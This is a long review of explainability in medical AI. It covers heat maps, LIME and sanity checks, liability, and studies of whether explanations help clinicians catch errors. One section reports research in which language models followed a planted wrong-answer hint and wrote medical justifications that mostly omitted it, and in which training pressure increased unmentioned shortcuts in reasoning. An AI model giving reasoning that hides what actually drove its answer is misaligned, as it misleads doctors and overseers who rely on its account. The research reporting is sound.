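People may demand more explanation from machines because they think they already understand doctors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge tested this in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, using five experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, participants rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, tried to explain the process, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more for doctors than for algorithms, which suggests that they had overestimated how well they understood doctors.

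In a later experiment, the researchers gave some participants a short explanation of how the doctor or algorithm decides. The participants rated their understanding and willingness to use the service on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Doctor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, no explanation | 5.31 | 4.20 |
| Understanding, with explanation | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| Willingness, no explanation | 5.18 | 4.61 |
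| Willingness, with explanation | 5.32 | 5.31 |

Without an explanation, people felt they understood the algorithm much less well than the doctor and were less willing to use it. A short explanation almost eliminated both differences. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision makers than from algorithms. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

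These results weaken one argument for treating machines differently. People who say an algorithm should explain itself because doctors can may be overestimating how well doctors explain their own decisions. But the demand for reasons could still be justified, since people could respond by asking more of doctors too. The experiments also measured how well people felt they understood, and a few sentences can produce that feeling without enabling anyone to spot an error. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't explain why doctors, who know more about clinical judgment, also ask for reasons.

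### When the tool does better than doctors

The burden of proving accuracy has become easier to meet. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented to the public. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI examines all the information about a patient at once. MAI-DxO instead works in steps, simulating a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, which examination findings matter and which tests to order. It revises its hypotheses and plans after each result.

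Researchers tested Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. In another study earlier in the year, researchers gave an OpenAI model the records of emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

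The Microsoft figures also put an upper limit on how often these physicians could have been right to overrule the system. The system was wrong in 17% of the difficult cases, and the physicians were right in 36%. Even if the physicians had solved every case the system missed, both would have been right in another 19%, and the system alone in the remaining 64%. So when only one side was right, it was the system at least 79% of the time (64 out of 81). The same calculation gives at least 73% for the emergency cases.

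Anyone who claims that a typical doctor working alone diagnoses such written cases better than the best AI now has to produce evidence. The burden of proof has not shifted for every comparison, because the researchers tested physicians individually and did not test specialist teams. Doctors on a ward can also see and examine the patient, and may notice something that never enters the record. A general feeling that doctors know better is no longer a good reason to overrule a program, but the doctor whose patient had taken paracetamol had a specific reason to overrule the antibiotic program.

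The tool's developers still bear the burden of showing that it benefits patients. EconoTimes notes that simulated cases can't establish whether patients would receive better treatment or live longer. Difficult cases from a journal are also of little use for estimating how often the system would order needless tests for someone with a minor illness. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients interact with the system and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This would test the system's accuracy on real patients, but not whether they fare better.

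These results raise p enough that a hospital should have a reason for refusing even to test such a system, but they don't yet show that the hospital should let the system make decisions.

### Liability for ignoring good advice

The risk of a lawsuit also affects whether a doctor follows or overrules a tool. In 2019, the American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analysed how malpractice law would treat doctors who use AI. A doctor is generally liable only if the care fell below the accepted standard and the patient was injured as a result. Liability therefore depends mostly on whether the AI recommended standard care.

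Suppose a program recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the program is right but the doctor gives the usual dose, the doctor will probably not be liable, even if the patient dies as a result. If the program is wrong and the doctor follows it, the doctor probably will be liable. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Price and colleagues point out that this loses much of AI's potential value, since a tool can improve on ordinary care only when it recommends something different.

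The law makes doctors bear the risk of harm (H) but gives them little share of the benefit (B), so they may demand far more certainty than their patients would want. An explanation might help them defend an unusual decision in court, which gives them a practical reason to ask for one even if it doesn't improve the decision.

Jurors might not follow the legal analysis. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, doctors got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard care. This suggests that a doctor who rejects an AI's advice can't count on standard care as a defence.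 But the participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the experiment is only a rough guide to real trials.

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that once machines diagnose clearly better than doctors, malpractice law will eventually push doctors and hospitals to use them. A doctor who overruled the machine would then have to justify doing so. Froomkin and colleagues worried that hospitals might stop employing people who could check the machines, and that later systems would have fewer human diagnoses to learn from. They proposed changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

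## Whether the reasons a system gives are its real ones

A doctor who has to defend following or overruling a program will probably turn to the explanation that came with its output. That helps only if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise the doctor defends the decision with reasons that had nothing to do with the output, and is no better able to notice a fault like the asthma rule. Interpretable models avoid this problem, but black boxes depend on post hoc explanations, which are common. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* cites a survey in which 37% of diagnostic test studies in radiology included some form of explanation. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, are the most common kind.

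### Two ways to explain a black box

A heat map starts from a finished network whose weights no longer change. For a photograph of a mole, the simplest version works like this:

1. The network processes the photograph and outputs a score for cancer, say 0.9.
2. A program calculates how much the score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. This is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. A gradient of 0.002 means that one extra unit of brightness would raise the score by about 0.002.
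3. The program does the same for every pixel, gives the pixels with the largest gradients the strongest colours, and lays the result over the photograph.

Developers have produced many variants. Grad-CAM applies the calculation to one of the network's late layers, where each value covers a larger patch of the original image, so it produces smooth blobs instead of scattered dots. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which makes the resulting map crisper.

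Rudin objects that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". If the map highlights a mole, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to its border, its colour or the ink a surgeon had drawn around it.

The other common method fits a simple model around a single prediction. The best-known version is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Take the antibiotic program and the patient who had taken paracetamol:

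1. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for instance with a higher temperature or a greater age.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and stores the outputs.
3. It fits a simple formula to these outputs, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient.
4. The doctor reads the formula as the explanation.

With four records and invented numbers, the outputs might look like this:

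| Record | Risk of severe infection |
|---|---|
| As entered (36.8 °C, age 40) | 5% |
| Temperature changed to 39 °C | 15% |
| Age changed to 70 | 7% |
| Both changed | 17% |

The formula "5%, plus 10 points for a fever, plus 2 points for being 70" reproduces all four results. A doctor who reads it learns that a fever would have tripled the risk, so the paracetamol matters. A related method, SHAP, takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the facts in the record.

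### Agreement for the wrong reason

The numbers in that example were chosen to fit perfectly. Real black boxes are more complicated, and a simple model can match their outputs very closely and still be wrong about what produced them.

Suppose a black box reads chest X-rays and, like the model at Mount Sinai, has learned to recognise a portable X-ray machine. It rates every patient scanned on that machine as high risk and everyone else as low risk. Staff mostly use the machine for patients who are too breathless to walk to the X-ray department. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

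| Black box's rating | Severely breathless | Not severely breathless |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (portable machine) | 95 | 5 |
| Low risk (fixed machine) | 15 | 885 |

The developers fit a simple model to these ratings using only medical facts. The resulting rule, "high risk if severely breathless", agrees with the black box on 980 of the 1,000 patients. Doctors would find this rule convincing because breathlessness is a sensible reason to worry, but the black box did not use breathlessness in any of its ratings. The 15 breathless patients scanned on the fixed machine are in the most danger, because the black box rates them low risk and the explanation leads doctors to think it would rate them high risk.

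The rule could match every rating and still be wrong about the cause. This would happen if staff used the portable machine for all the breathless patients and nobody else. Changing one fact at a time, as LIME can, would expose the error only if somebody had included the machine among the facts.

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so nobody would need the original. This is true of an explanation of the whole model, but not of an explanation of one prediction. "A fever would have added 10 points" can be exactly right about one patient while leaving out nearly everything else about the model.

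### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned ought to change if someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made heat maps for a network that recognises objects in photographs, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

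Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the researchers scrambled the model's weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers they scrambled. Maps from two other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, so a viewer might have noticed little change. But these maps also show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, and that information disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

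In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrongly labelled examples and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it never explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

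The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training or a neural network. This may be why people trusted them, since a crisp outline of a tumour looks like a good reason to diagnose one, whatever the network responded to.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore work for some tasks, but a hospital can't assume that its own task is one of them.

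### Heat maps and radiologists' markings

A common test of heat maps for medical images checks whether the hottest point on the map falls inside a region that experts have marked. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review, reports a benchmark in which Grad-CAM's hottest point was on the lesion in about 41% of cases. That is probably much better than chance, since a lesion usually takes up a small part of the breast, but a radiologist who relied on the hottest point would look in the wrong place more than half the time. The results for chest X-rays are similar. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* describes a comparison of seven methods in which Grad-CAM did best, though all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

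These scores are harder to interpret than the scrambling test. When the hottest point misses the lesion, the map may be unfaithful. Or it may be correctly showing, as a doctor would want, that the network relied on something else, such as the mark of a portable machine. A hit is also ambiguous because an edge detector might highlight a lesion with a sharp border. Comparing the map with radiologists' markings measures how well it matches their judgment, not how faithfully it represents the network.

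Many studies do not go that far. Of the 14 in the mammography review, five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and two tested them on data from elsewhere. Some developers avoid the problem by making the map part of the prediction. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that assesses an X-ray patch by patch. Its AUC on ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network.

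### False understanding and useful approximations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021) that regulators should not make explanations a strict requirement for medical AI. They object to post hoc explanations, which come from a second model that developers fit to the black-box model's predictions rather than to patient outcomes. They say these explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better.

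Babic and colleagues add that these explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. They also do not think such explanations help much after a mistake. An investigator needs to know what the black box computed, and an approximation may point to the wrong cause. Many systems consist of several black boxes, so the investigator would have to combine several partial explanations. A rule that allowed only models with good approximations would also exclude some of the most complex ones, which may be the most accurate for images and genetic data.

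They make an exception for rationing. If a program's predictions of kidney damage decided who got scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate. In other cases they would rely on clinical trials, and also let users change the inputs and see what the black box returns.

That last proposal could solve much of the problem of the patient who took paracetamol. The doctor enters a temperature of 39 °C and reads the new risk. No second model is involved, so the answer is sure to reflect how the system itself behaves. But the doctor has to think of the right fact to change, the altered record may describe a patient unlike any in the training data, and nobody can usefully change the pixels of a scan this way.

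Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to give health workers well-founded trust in decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation instead. They are less dismissive of other uses. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This distinction makes sense, because a doctor can learn very little from one heat map that highlights the corner of an X-ray, but if hundreds of maps highlight the same corner, an auditor has a reason to look there and might find the mark of the portable machine.

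Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply most directly to both papers in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, the preprint of their article in the Hastings Center Report. They accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does and may miss the kind of false clues an auditor would look for, but they deny that this makes the explanations useless. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and passengers can still reach the right station using a railway map that distorts distances.

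In a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input did. This is the best evidence about understanding that Hatherley and colleagues offer. They argue that doctors with this ability have some causal understanding of the system, so they can judge how much weight to give its output and explain their reasoning to patients. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists detected lung lesions more accurately with heat maps. They would combine explanations with information about who built the system, how the builders tried to avoid bias and how reliable it has been.

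It is better to judge an explanation by whether it correctly tells the doctor what would change the output than by how closely it resembles the black box's calculations. The fever formula meets this standard, but the breathlessness rule gives the wrong rating for 15 of the 110 breathless patients, the ones for whom a correct explanation matters most. A demonstration in which the rule seemed to fit wouldn't reveal these errors, so developers who offer explanations should test them on altered cases.

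Hatherley and colleagues concede part of the critics' case in a footnote about a manager who rejects an upgrade to the company's technology. The manager cites the budget but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but the manager would still refuse if the money became available. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation can be medically sound and still mislead a doctor about when the advice would change.

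They do not think post hoc explanations solve the whole problem of black boxes. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, is more sceptical and concludes that current methods cannot overcome either opacity or the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Reasons in fluent medical prose

When Watson and colleagues published their article in 2019, medical AI gave no reasons for its predictions. Since about 2023, doctors and patients have increasingly consulted language models, which readily give reasons. A doctor can ask for a diagnosis and get a tidy argument that cites the symptoms, the blood results and the alternatives. The complaint about verdicts without reasons no longer applies to these systems, but the argument may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

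A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. If it writes its reasoning first, the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can influence it. But the question is also part of the input, so the model may give the same answer whatever the reasoning contains. Researchers can't tell which happened just by reading the reasoning. They have to change something, such as the reasoning itself, and see whether the answer changes.

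In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models of 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. For each answer, the models listed up to five steps of reasoning, each with a supporting quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

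Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so this finding is less damning than it sounds. One question described a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. A model could have used all three clues and still reached the diagnosis after the hair was removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can't capture such combinations.

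In their other main experiment, which is harder to explain away, they added to each question a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points |

Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two almost never did. They usually gave medical reasons for an answer they would not have given without the hint. In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis. The doctor would then read what looks like an independent second opinion but largely repeats the diagnosis in the letter.

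Some researchers dispute that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title says that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They have a point, because an account can be true but incomplete, and Afolabi and colleagues limited the models to short answers when they asked for separate steps. But the doctor with the referral letter needs the part that was left out.

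Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined the written reasoning of 11 smaller models with public weights. They changed one clinical detail in a question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness, and checked whether the reasoning or the answer reflected the change. In 72.9% of cases, neither did. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", for instance, one model still wrote about the acute kind and recommended the same drug.

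The figure of 72.9% probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models mostly had no need to change their answers. A doctor who thought the patient's age irrelevant might not mention it either. Two other results from Xu and colleagues suggest more strongly that the reasoning contributed little to the answers on these questions. Accuracy hardly changed when they corrupted the reasoning and had the models continue from it, and the models did just as well when they weren't asked to reason. Reasoning may contribute more when larger models work through harder cases, but Xu and colleagues could not check this for the three commercial models they tested, because the reasoning was unavailable.

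Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In a small experimental run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers who reward a medical model for reasoning that doctors approve of could run a similar risk.

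Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a doctor. In Swartout's terms, it may be a sound justification even if it is a poor account of the computation. If a model diagnoses the immune disorder and cites the baby's silver hair and white blood cells, the doctor can examine the hair, look at the blood smear and consult a textbook. None of these checks depends on how the model reached the diagnosis. For many decisions, a justification that passes these checks may be all the doctor needs. The skin cancer network gave no reasons that a doctor could check this way.

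Checking that the cited facts are true does not reveal whether the model selected them to fit a conclusion it took from another source, such as a referral letter. The patient's record may contain enough findings to support both the letter's incorrect diagnosis and the correct one. A doctor who suspects this can delete the letter's suggestion and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, that is evidence that the suggestion influenced it, which the model's written reasoning left out.

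## Whether explanations help doctors catch the system's errors

A doctor who deletes the suggestion in a referral letter and runs the model again must already suspect that something is wrong. Supporters of explanations expect the reasons to raise that suspicion when the advice is bad. Critics fear that reasons will make bad advice more convincing and so increase automation bias. Researchers can test both claims by giving doctors correct and incorrect advice, with and without explanations, and recording what they decide.

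### Counting what doctors accept and reject

Suppose a tool offers one diagnosis for each patient, and the doctor either accepts or replaces it. Let a be the share of patients for whom the tool is right. Let o be the rate at which doctors override correct advice, and c the rate at which they replace wrong advice with the correct diagnosis. Then

team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a tool is right for 90% of patients, and doctors override 5% of its correct advice and fix 20% of its errors. Of 1,000 patients, 855 get a correct diagnosis because the doctor accepted good advice, and 20 because the doctor caught a mistake. Doctors and the tool together are therefore right for 87.5% of patients.

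The hospital could instead buy a tool that gives reasons but is right for only 87% of patients. If doctors still override 5% of its correct advice, they will accept correct advice for about 826 patients. To reach 875 correct diagnoses, they would also have to correct about 49 of the tool's 130 errors, or 37%. The reasons would have to nearly double the rate at which doctors catch errors to make up for three percentage points of accuracy.

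Often the hospital gives up no accuracy, because developers add an explanation to the same tool. The result then depends on how doctors react:

| Doctors' reaction | o | c | Team accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5% | 20% | 87.5% | 20 |
| Explanation makes them more discerning | 5% | 40% | 89.5% | 40 |
| Explanation makes them more trusting | 2% | 5% | 88.7% | 5 |
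| They accept everything | 0% | 0% | 90.0% | 0 |

An explanation that only makes doctors more trusting improves the average, even though they miss three quarters of the errors they used to catch. Correct advice is nine times as common as wrong advice in this example, so small changes in o outweigh large changes in c. Doctors who accept all the advice do best of all. Doctors can improve on this tool only if their c is more than nine times their o. The formula counts all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole.

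A rise in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that explanations help doctors catch errors. A rise in trust doesn't show this either, because it only means that doctors are more willing to follow advice. Trust is warranted to the extent that doctors follow correct advice more readily than wrong advice. The difference between the two acceptance rates, c − o, is 15 points without an explanation, 35 when the explanation makes doctors more discerning and 3 when it makes them more trusting.

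### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong thing

To test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors, researchers need a tool that is wrong for a reason the explanation reveals. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, deliberately built several such tools. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and gave them short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused the respiratory failure.

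The clinicians read nine vignettes. Two had no AI input and gave the researchers a baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heat maps along with the predictions. According to The Hospitalist, the last vignette offered a hypothetical colleague's opinion instead.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as these patients' low bone density. A clinician who understood the maps could have worked out that the model was responding to age.

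| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more than those who did not, but the margins of error overlap widely. With the biased models, those who saw heat maps lost 2.3 points less, a difference that chance could easily explain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

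The Hospitalist reports that the loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have. Sarah Jabbour told the publication that the team had considered the explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice the fault. They may have missed it partly because most were not looking for it. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

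Some clinicians may also trust the model even when its explanation seems wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in paediatric care in which explanations sometimes contradicted known medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This can be a reasonable conclusion, since AI sometimes finds patterns unknown to medicine, as with the program that detected diabetes from a few spoken words, but a doctor who reasons this way can explain away almost any warning sign.

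### What the vignettes leave out

Vignettes differ from hospital practice in ways that could make the results look either better or worse. Clinicians may have taken less care than they would with a patient because nobody would come to harm, but they also had no other patients to attend to. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably compound errors caused by automation bias.

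The clinicians in the experiment also had little chance to learn the model's biases, because each saw only three biased predictions. A doctor who uses a tool for months and finds out what was wrong with each patient might notice that it diagnoses pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80. And because the clinicians worked from written cases, they could not order another test or ask a colleague, as a doctor on a ward can.

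The biased models supplied half of the AI predictions, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. If a model were biased for fewer patients, the gains for the rest might outweigh the losses. By the study's central estimates, a hospital would lose accuracy overall once the bias affected more than about a fifth of its patients, or about a third if it also used heat maps. These thresholds are rough because the estimates for the heat maps are uncertain. An overall average would also hide the harm to the affected patients.

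The study shows that clinicians can miss a clearly visible fault, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a hospital. It also tested only one type of explanation, and hospital clinicians may be worse than radiologists at interpreting a heat map of an X-ray.

### Studies that found a benefit

Several experiments have found that explanations help, but some of them could not have detected the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed chest X-rays to 222 physicians, who were radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, and some also had a mark showing where the condition was visible. The marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.66%, which put them level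 with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.41%, which could have been due to chance.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the physicians could go wrong only by overriding it. The marks may have helped just by making them more willing to accept it. This is a real benefit, especially for someone who reads few X-rays, but it provides no information about c. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, as noted in its discussion section.

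Two studies of melanoma compared explained advice with plain advice from an AI system. In one, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues designed a system to explain its diagnoses much as a dermatologist would. According to the 2023 preprint, compared with plain AI advice, the explanations made clinicians more confident in their own diagnoses and more trusting of the system, but not more accurate.

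A later study, the 2024 preprint *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a modest gain from explanations. In it, 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles while researchers tracked their eye movements. Explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 percentage points over plain AI advice. It rose from 77.8% to 81.0% among dermatologists tracked by webcam and from 84.0% to 86.3% among those tracked with a dedicated device. More experienced dermatologists gained no more or less than others.

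The dermatologists looked longer at images when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement made them think harder. But the gain is an average over correct and incorrect advice, so the explanations may have helped dermatologists spot errors, or may only have led them to accept more of the system's correct diagnoses.

In studies that added heat maps to an already helpful AI prediction, the extra benefit was small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance.

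Other trials test predictions and explanations only together. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they saw a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. No group saw only the predictions, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

### Fluent reasons for the public and for physicians

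Heat maps may fail partly because doctors find them hard to interpret. A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same AI system's advice. One group saw only the prediction and a confidence figure. The others saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

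In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right for exactly ten of the 12. On average, AI advice raised people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect on accuracy, in percentage points, depended on whether the AI was right:

| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
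|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The forms of advice that helped people most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, because people followed the advice more closely without getting better at judging it. The language model's explanations still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanations would lose that advantage once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

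The explanations of wrong predictions rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma. The language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognised warning sign but does not prove cancer. A reader could have confirmed the asymmetry and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

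*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a comparison of written and visual explanations, found the same danger. Explanations helped participants when correct ones came with correct advice and flawed ones with wrong advice. But when the AI was wrong, a correct explanation misled participants into accepting the advice. More accurate explanations will therefore not always help doctors catch errors, because a doctor may take a true remark about the image as support for a wrong diagnosis.

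In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 153 primary care physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph, with hundreds of possible answers. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and the plain prediction with its confidence figure helped most. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong answer.

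This is only limited evidence that medical training protects against automation bias, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. They started at 11.5%, so they could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the members of the public started near 70% and lost 21. Xu and colleagues also caution that the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were so different. Medical students are a fairer comparison, since they did the same task as the physicians. They deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, so experience probably offers some protection.

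Radiologists may also benefit from longer reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from the language model GPT-4. One group received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another received five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third received a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. The group that saw step-by-step arguments had the best overall accuracy, which is evidence against giving doctors no written reasoning. But overall accuracy can improve even when doctors catch fewer of the system's errors.

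### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Doctors can check a citation, unlike a network's calculations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts, answers a dermatology question and shows the passages it based the answer on. Forty-six physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

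The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. The published counts also provide the values for the formula. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases where CORA was right (o) and a correct one in 33.7% of the cases where it was wrong (c). Their accuracy would have been about five points higher if they had accepted all of CORA's answers.

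The physicians who used CORA caught its errors only when they already had the right answer. In 44 decisions, both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, and none of the physicians then found the correct answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, however, reports that explanations helped people without medical training who were interpreting radiology reports. When both they and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation shifted their judgment towards the right answer, so explanations can sometimes prompt people to reconsider.

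Chanda and colleagues then looked at the cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. The outcome depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
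| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, none of its sources could have established the answer. A passage might discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Physicians who took such a passage as support usually gave up a correct answer.

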